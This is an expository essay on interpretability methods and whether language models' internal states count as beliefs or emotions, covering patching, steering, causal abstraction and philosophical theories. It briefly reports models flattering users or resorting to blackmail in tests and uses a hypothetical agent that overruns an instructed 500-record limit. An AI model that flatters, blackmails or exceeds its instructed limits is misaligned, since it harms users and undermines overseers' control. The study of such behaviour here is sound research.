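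In an invented example, this preference is 4 on the original prompt, which makes Austin about 55 times as probable as Sacramento. On the altered prompt it is −2, which makes Sacramento about 7 times as probable as Austin. The researchers save the activations from the original run. They then run the altered prompt again, but at one point in the network they put back the saved activation and let the network compute the rest from there. The preference is now 2.5. Altering the prompt had lowered the preference by 6, and restoring one activation raised it by 4.5:

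(2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 4.5 / 6 = 75%

Restoring this activation recovers 75% of the effect. If one layer passes the information about Texas to another, restoring the activation at either layer might recover 75%. The percentages for different activations can therefore add up to more than 100%, so recovering 75% does not mean that three quarters of the cause is located in this activation.

The researchers should also do the reverse, putting the activation from the Oakland run into the Dallas run. If the preference falls only from 4 to 3.5, the activation was enough to restore most of the preference, but the preference hardly depends on it, probably because some other route carries the same information. Joshi and colleagues warn that researchers often call a component "the mechanism" when they have shown only that changing it is enough to shift the output, and they recommend testing in both directions.

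In an experiment on the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed a group of the model's internal parts that they had labelled "Texas" and activated the ones labelled "California". The model then answered "Sacramento". Here the model evidently works out the state before naming the capital, although the researchers also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin operating at the same time.

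**Steering** pushes the activations in a chosen direction. If h is the list of activations at some layer and v is a list of the same length, researchers replace h with h + αv, where the number α sets how hard they push. They can also hold a single feature at a chosen level, where a feature is a pattern of activation that often corresponds to something people recognise. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss a case in which Anthropic's researchers held a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

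Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the model uses the feature to produce its output, and that the feature does not just accompany mentions of the bridge. Joshi and colleagues would be more cautious. Steering shows that people can control the model's behaviour through a direction, but that direction may mix several concepts, and the model may not ordinarily use it. The caution seems justified for an intervention at ten times the normal maximum, far beyond anything that happens when the model runs undisturbed. There is better evidence that the feature concerns the bridge, since it responds to descriptions in several languages and to pictures, and responds most strongly only when the bridge is present. Still, researchers have found other cases where a probe reads a concept accurately from a direction but steering along it does not reliably change what the model does.

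### Comparing a network with a simpler causal model

These experiments test one component or direction at a time. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed causal abstraction, a way to test a whole hypothesis about how a network computes something. Researchers express the hypothesis as a small causal model whose variables people can understand, then intervene on both the model and the network and check whether they behave alike.

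Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is a small model that first computes S, the sum of the first two, and then adds the third. The researchers choose a group of activations that might hold S, and run the network on (1, 2, 3) and (4, 6, 5). In the small model, they replace the first input's S, which is 3, with the second's, which is 10, so the small model predicts 10 + 3 = 13. In the network, they copy the chosen activations from the second run into the first. If the network also outputs 13, the two agree. If the activations instead held the sum of the last two numbers, the network would output 1 + 11 = 12.

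The researchers repeat this with many pairs of inputs and report how often the small model and the network agree, which is called interchange intervention accuracy. High accuracy is better evidence than matching outputs alone, because any correct method of addition gives the same answers on undisturbed inputs. The result supports the claim that the small model matches the network for these variables and these inputs, given where the researchers chose to locate each variable in the network.

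### How a model wrote a rhyme

The best-known result in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* comes from asking Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet. Lindsey and colleagues supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

A model that produces one token at a time might select a rhyme only when it reaches the last word of the second line, so the rhyme would not affect the earlier words. Anthropic says its researchers expected roughly this. Alternatively, something inside the model might determine the last word early and influence the words leading up to it.

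Individual components of a language model are hard to interpret because each one usually responds to many unrelated things. So the researchers trained a second network to approximate the first, using 30 million features, most of which are inactive at any given time and which often correspond to recognisable concepts. They traced which features influenced which others in producing the word "rabbit". This gave them a hypothesis about the original model, which they tested by intervening on that model.

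In the tracing, features for words that rhyme with "it" were active at the line break after "grab it", before the model had written any of the second line. Features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit", were also active there. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports that when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model ended the line with "habit". When they suppressed the rhyming feature instead, it ended the line with "jaguar".

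The researchers also suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activated a "green" feature from another poem, testing this at one token at a time. The intervention affected the last word only when they applied it at the line break. If the "green" feature simply made the model more likely to say "green" whenever it was active, we would expect the intervention to work just before the last word too. The features also affected words in the middle of the line. The "rabbit" feature contributed to "like", which sets up a comparison, and when the researchers suppressed it, the model wrote a transition that suited "habit".

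When the researchers let the model write the whole line again, the sentence structure changed to fit the new ending. They tried the "rabbit" and "green" features on a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the word they had chosen in 70% of cases. For instance, after a first line about moonlight, activating "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In one published example, activating "rabbit" gave a line that ended in "hare", so perhaps that feature has more to do with the animal than with the word.

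This is good evidence that activity at the line break helped cause the ending and some of the words before it. Researchers call this "planning", a word we also use for what people do when they form intentions. The experiments don't require us to attribute intentions to the model, and we can report every result without using the word.

Much of the computation remains unexplained. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model does not always plan or because their second network lacked the right features. Across all the prompts they tried, their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter, and they published those successes. They say that even in these cases they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The second network reproduces the model imperfectly, and the researchers can measure the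 differences but not interpret them. They also took as given the model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves from one token to another, and did not explain how the model produced them.

### Swapping one concept for another

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported a way to find such internal states that requires less computation, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They applied it to more recent models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer, they measured how a tiny change in that layer's activations would change the final layer's activations at the current token and later ones, then averaged the results over a thousand prompts. This is written J = E[∂h_final / ∂h], where h is the activations at the earlier layer and E is the average. The result gives a direction in the activations for each token in the vocabulary. More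 activity in the direction for "spider" would, on average, make the model more likely to say "spider" at some point.

The averaging makes this useful because it picks out states that generally dispose a model to say a word, whether or not the model is about to say it. The researchers can read which words are prominent at a given point. They can also swap two words by exchanging the amounts of activation in their directions and leaving everything else unchanged.

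The researchers repeated the rhyming experiment with the line "The soldier marched into the night". Before writing the second line, the model had "fight" among its prominent words, and it then wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light". They made the swap at every token, so the new ending could mean only that they had pushed the model to say "light". That explains the change from "coming" to "morning" less well, since "morning" came before the rhyme. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, takes this change to show that the model also computes which word would naturally come before the planned one. He makes this point in his part of *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues.

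A larger test used 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step. To complete "the number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to get from webs to spider and from spider to 8. When the researchers swapped the intermediate concept "spider" for "ant", the answer became 6. Across the 50 prompts, such swaps produced the answer matching the new concept in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

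Swapping "spider" for "ant" took effect earlier in the network than swapping "8" for "6". This is evidence against the possibility that the direction for "ant" contains a bit of "6" and so gives the model the answer directly, because then both swaps should work at the same layers. Nanda finds this persuasive, and he and two junior colleagues replicated the paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from a different developer. But on some of the prompts he looked at there, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate step, so the two may not be as clearly separated in every model.

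The same paper has a clear example of a model containing information that it does not use for a given task. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and found "Spanish" among the prominent words whatever they asked it to do. They then swapped "Spanish" for "French". The model answered "French" when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, and could still tell when a French sentence had been inserted into the text. Results were similar across eight passages. Someone with only a probe would have found "Spanish" in every case, and might have inferred that this state kept the model writing in Spanish.

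In another experiment, the researchers made a probe for the unstated step in each of 90 questions by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same thing. They split the probe's direction into a combination of the word directions they had found, which typically made up only 10 to 15% of the probe's variance, and a remainder. Swapping the word-direction component changed the answer to match in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, but only 6% when the researchers blocked it from acting through the word directions. So most of what the probe picked up had little direct influence on the answer.

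The method finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, it shows which concepts are present but not how they relate, and the prominent words are sometimes unintelligible. Gurnee and colleagues cannot predict which tasks will depend on these states. Nanda expects false positives, and he thinks errors in the directions matter more when researchers use them to intervene than when they only read them. He would use the method mainly to generate hypotheses, which other methods would then have to test.

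### When several explanations fit

Even a well-designed set of interventions may support more than one explanation. Take a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. It might compute whether at least one input is 1 and then rule out the case where both are. Or it might compute "A without B" and "B without A" separately and combine the results. Both methods give the right output for all four possible inputs, so researchers have to look for the intermediate steps inside the network to tell them apart. But a network with many activations may have some that match the steps of each method.

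Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available evidence could determine its value. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) asks whether mechanistic interpretability is identifiable. Researchers have shown that many different algorithms can be aligned with the same network by the standards of causal abstraction, which is a reason to doubt that it is.

Methods that look for features without being told what to look for have a related problem, which is that different sets of features can preserve the same information. Suppose two internal quantities, a and b, track speech and music. Someone could instead record a + b and a − b, from which a and b are easy to recover, but neither of these tracks speech or music alone. Researchers usually prefer descriptions in which few features are active at once, which narrows the choice but does not guarantee a unique result. Convincing labels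 written by people or other models do not help much either. Joshi and colleagues point out that such labels can score well even on random structure.

They compare the problem to working out which of two iron filings is magnetised. Looking at the filings or weighing them will not show which one it is, but a magnet will. Similarly, researchers studying a language model need cases where two possible explanations predict different behaviour. If cheerful texts in the data are always about holidays, analysing them cannot distinguish a feature for cheerfulness from one for holidays, so the researchers need some gloomy texts about holidays.

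Causal abstraction has a more specific weakness, which depends on how researchers translate between activations and the variables of the small model. In the example of adding three numbers, if they allow any mathematical function as the translation, the translation can itself do the adding as long as the three numbers are recoverable from the activations. The network will then seem to compute S even if it doesn't. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) argues that causal abstraction is vacuous without restrictions on the translation. In its experiments, flexible translations gave over 80% agreement on untrained networks with random weights.

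The usual restriction is to allow only linear translations, which are too simple to do much computing themselves. This assumes that networks store information linearly. If they sometimes don't, the restricted test will miss real mechanisms, while the unrestricted test will still find ones that don't exist. A partial remedy is to run the same test on an untrained network and compare the scores. If the trained network scores 85%, that is good evidence for the proposed mechanism when the untrained network scores 10%, but almost no evidence when it scores 80%.

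### From averages to a single output

People usually want to explain one event, such as why the agent went past record 500 that afternoon, but most experiments on activations report an average over many prompts. If ablating a component lowers the preference for refusing by 2 on average, it may lower it by 2 on every prompt, or by 4 on half of them and not at all on the rest, in which case the average is wrong for every individual prompt.

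Joshi and colleagues say that claims about what would have happened on a particular prompt are largely unverifiable without further controlled data. This seems too strong when researchers have the model and the prompt, because they can change an activation, rerun the prompt and observe the result. In discussing refusals, Joshi and colleagues accept that a successful intervention of this kind would support a claim about that one run. It would not support a claim about other prompts.

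Deciding what to hold fixed is still difficult. "If this component had been inactive, the model would have answered" may be true when researchers replace the component's activation with zero and false when they replace it with an average. It may also depend on whether they let later layers compensate. When the output involves random draws, researchers also have to decide whether to reuse the same draws. That choice matters a great deal for an agent, because one different word in its notes changes the input to everything it does afterwards. The agent stayed within the limit in all but a few of the engineers' reruns with a reminder, so it is very likely, but not certain, that a reminder would have prevented the original overrun.

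Joshi and colleagues' main proposal is that researchers state exactly what quantity they are estimating, which interventions would reveal it, and which other explanations their evidence leaves open. They examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that readers could take roughly half to assert more than the evidence supported. For example, researchers wrote that a component "encodes" something when they had only shown that changing it altered the output. That proportion depends on how one reads such verbs, and Joshi and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the unsettled vocabulary of a young field.

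Some researchers, including Nanda, have suggested a more practical standard, which is to judge methods by how well they do on measurable tasks that bear on what people ultimately want. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on such a task is informative about new situations only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the task but fail elsewhere. How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. An engineer who wants the agent to stop at 500 in its current job may need to know only that repeating the instruction works. If the company plans to use the agent on jobs ten times as long, she also needs to know whether the reminder works because it is recent or because it gives the instruction a second time, since a single reminder at record 500 might have little effect by record 5,000.

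## When an internal representation counts as a belief

Someone could explain why the agent went past record 500 without mentioning beliefs or intentions, by pointing to a group of activations that made it more likely to continue. But researchers usually name the activations they find, and if they choose a name like "plan to finish" or "deception", they may be attributing an intention to the agent without arguing for it.

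Whether a feature's name attributes a belief or intention to the model depends on what the name means. Anthropic's researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active when the model flattered people, and called it "sycophancy". The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that someone can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, so the feature may correspond to a trait of the model and not to anything the model represents. Similarly, a feature called "deception" could be active whenever the output is misleading, in which case the name would describe only the output. It could also represent the concept of deception, and be active when the model processes a detective story. The name would attribute an intention to the model only if the feature were part of an attempt to deceive someone.

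Showing that a feature represents something is not enough to establish a belief. Chalmers notes that if a model's concepts of killing and of humans are both active, it might be representing *kill humans* or *don't kill humans*. A model that represents an earthquake may believe it happened, have it as a goal, or be supposing it for the sake of argument. Evidence for a belief therefore has to show which proposition the model represents and what its attitude to that proposition is.

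### What makes a state stand for something

Philosophers have several theories of what makes a physical state represent one thing and not another. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) applies the main ones to language models, often using a small model called Othello-GPT as an example. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", with no description of the rules or the board. It learned to give legal moves a high probability. The researchers then trained probes on its activations, which classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%.

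On informational theories, a state represents what it carries information about, as smoke carries information about fire. In Dretske's strict version, a state carries the information that p only if, under suitable background conditions, P(p | state) = 1. Other philosophers require only that the state make p more probable, so that P(p | state) > P(p). Othello-GPT's activations easily pass this weaker test. But the moves so far determine what is on the board, so activations that merely recorded the moves would pass too. A powerful enough probe could learn the rules of Othello and compute the board from that record, even if the model never did.

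The researchers therefore altered the activations to represent a different board. The model's moves changed to suit the altered board, even when no legal game could have produced it. This is good evidence that the model itself uses the information.

Teleological theories add that a state must have the function of carrying the information. Toads have states that respond to small, dark, moving things, and evolution preserved those states because they helped toads to catch flies. A state can then be in error, because it can fail to perform its function. Othello-GPT did not evolve, but training favoured weights that reduced its prediction errors, and Goldstein and Levinstein think this is similar enough to natural selection to give states functions. A critic could reply that training selected the model only for predicting moves. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that keeping track of the board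 is a good way to predict moves, so a state can have the function of tracking the board.

According to structural theories, a representation is like a map, in that its parts are related to one another as the things it represents are. To show this for the 64 squares, we would need more than accurate probes. We would also need evidence that the states for neighbouring squares are related in a way that matches their positions. The evidence for such structure is better in Llama 2, a family of language models from Meta. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained a simple probe on its activations for place names, and the resulting arrangement closely matched real geography, although the model had learned from text alone. Still, structure alone can't determine what a state represents, because the same relations may hold among different things, just as a map with no names on it might fit two islands of the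 same shape.

Even in Othello-GPT, it is not obvious what the states represent. Friedman and Duede (2026) point out in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that researchers get very different results if they classify the game by whose turn it is instead of by colour. If "mine" describes a state better than "black", Li and colleagues found a real state but misdescribed what it represents.

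### Whether the content does any work

The philosopher William Ramsey argued in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) that cognitive scientists call too many things representations. A gun's firing pin reliably responds to the trigger and makes the gun fire, but nobody thinks it represents the trigger. Ramsey thought that calling a state a representation requires explaining how it serves the system as a representation, not merely as a link in a chain of causes. He was most willing to accept states that a system uses as a map or model of something else.

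Othello-GPT plausibly meets this demand. When researchers change the model's internal representation of one square, the effect on its moves depends on the rest of the board, as it would in a real game. Many features have much less evidence. If researchers know only that a feature is active during flattery and that amplifying it produces more flattery, they have not yet shown that it does more than trigger flattery.

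In "How to Think about Mental Content" (2014), Frances Egan argues that the content people use to describe a computation is not part of the computational theory itself. The theory specifies a mathematical function. Part of the visual system, for instance, might compute where the intensity of light changes most sharply. In our surroundings those places are usually the edges of objects, so we say that it represents edges. In very different surroundings the same mechanism would compute the same function, but we might have to say that it represented shadows. Egan calls this kind of description a "gloss", which connects the computation with what we wanted to explain, in this case how people see objects.

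On this view, naming a feature adds nothing mental to a mechanistic explanation. In principle, someone could describe every step in Othello-GPT as arithmetic on activations, without mentioning a board, and predict the same outputs. We need the feature names to understand why this arithmetic produces legal moves. Chalmers agrees that a purely algorithmic description will often predict better than one in terms of content, but he thinks it would be very hard for people to follow and would miss generalisations.

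A gloss can still be wrong. An engineer who calls a feature "Texas" expects that suppressing it will disrupt the model's answers about Austin but not about Paris. If she is wrong, she has to change the name, even though the arithmetic is the same. So on Egan's view, researchers still need evidence to call a feature "deception".

### What a character believes

A system can represent a proposition without believing it. Someone watching Shakespeare's *Othello* has to keep in mind that Othello thinks Desdemona is unfaithful, but does not have to think so too.

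Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied how Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct keeps track of what characters in a story believe. In their simple stories, two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither knows what the other has done. The right answer is "coffee" if the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" if it is what Bob believes the cup contains. The model answered 95.7% of such questions correctly, and the researchers analysed only the ones it got right.

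The researchers found that the model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind in the story. At the end of the question about Carla and the cup, it retrieves the mark "second" for the drink that goes with them. It then uses this mark to look back at the story and retrieve the word "coffee". They call each of these two retrievals a lookback.

To test this, they ran the model on another story with the characters and containers in the opposite order and with new drinks, so that Carla filled her cup first, with tea. They copied the activations from the end of this run into the same position in the original run, one layer at a time. Copying a layer beyond 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea", as expected if those layers contain the word itself. Copying one of layers 34 to 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. This would be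 expected if those layers contain the mark "first", because the first drink in the original story is beer. Both changes happened almost every time in a sample of 80.

Other stories included a sentence about whether one character could see what the other was doing. In a story where Bob could not see Carla, the researchers replaced the activations at that sentence with activations from a story where he could. The model's answer about what Bob believed then changed from "unknown" to the drink in Carla's container. The researchers could not establish exactly what information the model retrieved in this case.

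These experiments are strong evidence that the model represents what the characters believe, since changing particular states changes which beliefs it attributes to them. They do not show that the model itself believes there is coffee in the cup. Given the same story, it answers "coffee" for Carla and "unknown" for Bob, and it can't hold both views. If it has a belief of its own here, that belief is presumably about the story, and the experiments did not test for one.

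A system may have little need for the idea of belief in the simpler stories. Each character knows only about the container they filled, so the system could answer correctly by retrieving whichever drink the story mentions with that character and container. The stories about who can see whom require more than this retrieval.

### Four conditions for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for counting an internal state as the model's own belief. They areדלooking for a state that represents a claim as true or false, or assigns it a probability, and that the model uses to produce its output. A state can meet each condition to a varying degree.

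The first condition is accuracy. On subjects where we would expect the model to have true beliefs, its internal representation should mostly mark claims correctly as true or false, or it could not help to explain why the model performs so well. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that seemed to meet this condition, but they used sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" and none like "Paris is not the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had evidently found something that went along with truth only in the original sentences. It is hard to rule out all such substitutes for truth, because researchers have to use claims whose truth is well settled, and most of these are also widely believed and easy to verify online.

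Coherence requires that the probabilities a model gives to related claims fit together. If the model gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.9, it should give "Paris is not in France" about 0.1, and rewording a claim should not change its probability. Researchers can check this without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1. Collin Burns and colleagues trained probes to look for coherence, but these too proved unreliable with negated sentences. A coherent representation may also track something other than the model's beliefs, such as what most Westerners consider true.

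Uniformity means that the model represents truth in the same way whatever the subject. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found some evidence against this, because the direction separating true from false statements about cities differed between affirmative and negative statements. Later results are more favourable to uniformity. According to Friedman and Duede, Marks and Tegmark argue that large enough models have a clear linear structure for truth that carries over from one set of statements to another. Bürger and colleagues found two directions, one that generalises to new subjects and one that depends on whether the statement is negated.

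Herrmann and Levinstein include uniformity among their criteria partly because it makes beliefs easier for people to read. If a model tracked truth differently for each subject, they would grant that it had beliefs in some sense, but not that it had a single representation of truth.

The last condition is use, which means the model must rely on the marks as one relies on a belief. Suppose a prompt describes someone going out in the rain who can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence of use. This example is imaginary, but Marks and Tegmark altered such states and changed whether a model labelled statements true or false. We expect a belief to guide much more than labelling. It is difficult to say what else to look for, because true beliefs would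 help a model both to inform people and to deceive them, and its output would be quite different in each case.

Friedman and Duede find no consensus on whether language models have beliefs in this sense. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that their conditions may not be met by any state, in which case they think describing models as having beliefs would probably not be very useful. Philosophers who take belief to be only a pattern in behaviour could disagree.

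### Networks without separate beliefs

In "Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology" (1990), William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon use neural networks to argue that people might have no beliefs. They start from the ordinary view that beliefs are separate items. On this view, someone can lose one belief and keep nearly all the others, or have two reasons for doing something and act on only one of them, as in Davidson's cases.

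Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) trained a small network to judge whether sixteen statements, such as "dogs have fur", were true. The network stored all sixteen in the same weights, and no part of it corresponded to any one statement. They concluded that if human memory works like this, people do not have beliefs, because nothing in the brain is the separate item we call a belief.

Ramsey, Stich and Garon's argument was about people, but researchers can test its premise about networks on language models. Features seem to count against that premise, because the researchers who swapped "spider" for "ant" changed one concept and left the rest of the question alone. The swap changed an activation, though, and the three philosophers were concerned with stored beliefs, which a network would hold in its weights.

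Kevin Meng and colleagues came closer to testing this when they edited a language model's weights so that it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". According to Chalmers, the edited model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, so the edit had changed more than one sentence. Yet it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", though someone who believed the tower was in Rome probably would.

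Most features correspond to concepts rather than whole propositions. Jiahai Feng and colleagues have made some progress with propositions. They trained probes for names and for countries, and another that identifies which name the model has linked with which country. Together, the probes can recover, for example, that Greg lives in Italy. But researchers still have to decide in advance what kinds of propositions to look for. Features may also be separate partly because the methods for finding them favour descriptions with few features active at once.

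These findings weaken the argument that language models can't have beliefs because they have no separate states, but don't show that models have beliefs. A separate state may instead represent a goal or what Carla believes. Chalmers rejects the demand for separate states and thinks a network can have beliefs even if its architecture is not built around them.

### A log of a model's attitudes

Chalmers wants researchers to go beyond concepts and explain what models do in terms of propositional attitudes, an approach he calls "propositional interpretability". Its main challenge is to build a "thought logging" system, which would use facts about a network's computations, and perhaps its surroundings, to list the network's most important attitudes as they change. For a system playing chess, the log might record the goal of winning, a degree of belief of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win,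 the goal of making that move, and then the move itself. A fuller version would also show which attitudes led to which.

To build such a log, researchers would need a way to work out a state's content from the model's computations. Chalmers thinks most theories of content rely on information (what a state correlates with in the world) or use (what the state causes). Probes provide evidence about information, and patching and steering provide evidence about use, but none of these methods comes close to producing a log. To use a probe, researchers usually have to choose a proposition in advance and know when it is true. A chain of thought is already in sentences, but it may omit or misdescribe what the model computed. Researchers have also paid much more attention to belief than to goals.

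People who doubt that language models have minds could still take part in this programme, because Chalmers allows for "generalised" attitudes that do not require a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat may represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have the goal of making it 70. This avoids a difficult dispute but makes the attributions weaker. If a thermostat can have a goal, we can know that the agent had the goal of correcting every record without knowing whether it wanted to in the way a clerk might.

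Goldstein and Levinstein are more confident that language models represent the world than that they have beliefs about it. They point out that nearly every theory explains belief partly by dispositions to act. For a chat model to have beliefs, its outputs would therefore have to be stable enough that we could best explain them as promoting goals. They found that models' play in games suggested this but did not establish it. Researchers can now also test whether an AI agent pursues the same end when they change its tools, the obstacles in its way or the wording of its task.

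### Starting from behaviour

Friedman and Duede argue that matching internal states to beliefs, desires and intentions is too fragile a method for deciding questions such as when to trust a model. Their main worry about belief comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it. A lawyer may accept for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent, and argue accordingly, without believing it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, while what someone accepts can depend on what is at stake. A state that marked claims as accepted could be accurate, coherent, uniform and in use, so it might meet all four conditions without being a belief.

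Friedman and Duede recommend starting from what models do in a wide range of circumstances. Researchers can vary a model's training, its prompts, its tools and how much of the earlier conversation it can draw on. Friedman and Duede give an example from neuroscience about fish that sense their surroundings with electric fields. Scientists had studied the fish by applying electrical signals to the whole body. They then observed the fish catching prey and found that signals from prey cover a much smaller area. When they applied signals to small areas, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

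Friedman and Duede think researchers can answer many of the most pressing questions while largely setting aside whether models have mental states. An explanation can therefore leave out beliefs without describing a model's internal mechanisms.

Friedman and Duede's objection to relying on a probe alone is strong, but behaviour alone may not separate belief from acceptance either. Suppose engineers find a state in the address-correcting agent that seems to mark "the limit is 500" as true. They leave the evidence for the limit unchanged, but in half the runs they add that exceeding it would do no harm. The agent exceeds the limit more often in those runs. It may have stopped accepting the limit, or it may still believe the limit is 500 but give it less weight. If the state also changes in those runs, that favours the first explanation; if it doesn't, that favours the second. The engineers therefore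 need both to vary the circumstances, as Friedman and Duede recommend, and to look inside the model, which Friedman and Duede would allow as part of a wider study of its behaviour.

### States named after emotions

It is especially tempting to take the name of an internal representation literally when it names a feeling. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for states in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to 171 emotion words, such as "desperate" and "calm". For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character with that emotion. The researchers averaged the activations over those stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. After further cleaning, this gave a direction in the model's activations for each emotion.

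These directions respond to more than emotional words. In one prompt, a user claims to feel great after taking the painkiller Tylenol and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to a life-threatening 8,000 milligrams, activity in the "terrified" direction increased in the later layers, although the user still claimed to feel great.

The directions also affect what the model does. The researchers asked the model to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, and gave each activity an Elo score, as used to rank chess players. They then steered with an emotion direction while the model processed half of the activities. The "blissful" direction raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" direction lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a gain of 212 would mean that the model picks an activity about 77% of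 the time instead of half the time. Sofroniew and colleagues report that such directions also influence how often the model flatters users or resorts to blackmail in tests.

They call this "functional emotions", and stress that the term does not imply that the model feels anything. The directions come from stories about characters, so the "desperate" direction primarily represents the concept of desperation, much as a state in the lookback study represents what Carla believes. A model can represent desperation without being desperate. But the states in the lookback study affected only the model's answers about other people, whereas the emotion directions affect its own choices, as an emotion would, which makes it harder to dismiss them as being only about someone else.

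An emotion also usually lasts for a while, but Sofroniew and colleagues did not find a lasting emotional state in the model. The directions track whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, which may be the user's or a third person's. The researchers trained another probe to detect what a speaker felt even when the speaker was not expressing it. On dialogues like those it was trained on, it was right between 39% and 83% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. On ordinary documents, however, it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of its training examples. The model may still retrieve an emotion from earlier in the text when needed.

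*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) compares these findings with research on emotion in people and animals and finds only partial support for calling the states emotions. Each emotion has a consistent direction in the model, unlike human emotions, whose patterns in the brain vary. The model's states change its output, but they do not reorganise attention, motivation and the speed of decisions as emotions do in animals.

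An engineer can report, without deciding whether the model has emotions, that activation along the "hostile" direction made it less likely to choose an activity. If she also expects the model to hold a grudge, as a hostile person might, she needs evidence of a state that lasts.

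## Attributing beliefs in order to predict behaviour

An engineer who expects a model to hold a grudge because it seems hostile is predicting its behaviour from a supposed state of mind. People routinely predict each other's behaviour this way, usually successfully, although they know almost nothing about each other's brains. It may work on language models too. Philosophers disagree about whether such success would show that a model has beliefs, or only that it is convenient to talk as if it did.

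### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) considered how someone playing against a chess computer might predict its moves. From the "physical stance", she would work them out from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. This always works in principle, but it would take far too long during a game. From the "design stance", she would ignore the hardware and rely on her knowledge of the program. If the program contains a rule for answering a certain opening, the computer will follow it unless something breaks.

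If she takes the "intentional stance", she does not need to know the program either. She assumes the computer knows where the pieces are, wants to win and will choose a good move. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes the general method. We treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. Most of the beliefs we attribute are true and concern things that matter to the system and that it has had a chance to learn. To attribute a false belief, we need to explain how the system came to hold it, for example because someone it had reason to trust lied to it.

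Attributing beliefs to a chess program seldom predicts a single move, but it may narrow a large number of legal moves to half a dozen worth considering. It is also riskier than examining the program itself, because the program may play badly.

The design stance is harder to use with a language model, because its computations come from training and there is no written program to consult. Mechanistic interpretability is partly an attempt to recover such a program. For now, someone who wants to predict what the agent will do at record 500 may find it easiest to ask what a conscientious clerk would do.

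### The claim that predictability is all there is to belief

Even someone who denies that chess computers have beliefs could use this method as a shortcut for predicting their moves. But Dennett also claimed that being a true believer is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour we can reliably predict this way. On his view, having a particular belief means that the interpretation that best predicts the system's behaviour includes that belief.

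If a thing has beliefs whenever attributing them predicts its behaviour, then far too many things seem to have beliefs. Dennett's example was the lectern in the room where he was speaking. If we suppose that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we correctly predict that it will stay put. He replied that this attribution gives us no new power to predict, because we already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose the belief and the desire to fit.

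A thermostat is a harder case, because attributing a belief to it is of some use in predicting its behaviour. Someone who knows nothing about its wiring can predict that it will turn off the boiler once it "believes" the room is warm enough. Dennett accepts this as a minimal case of belief, but he points out that a thermostat has no concept of heat. If we connected the same device to a water tank, it would control the water level instead.

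Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. It gets an eye that can see people shivering, and enough geography to infer that a room in Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It chooses its own fuel and buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition makes the device harder to move to another job without reorganising it, and makes its states more specifically about the temperature of the room it heats. Dennett finds no point in this series where real belief begins, and thinks people are at its far end.

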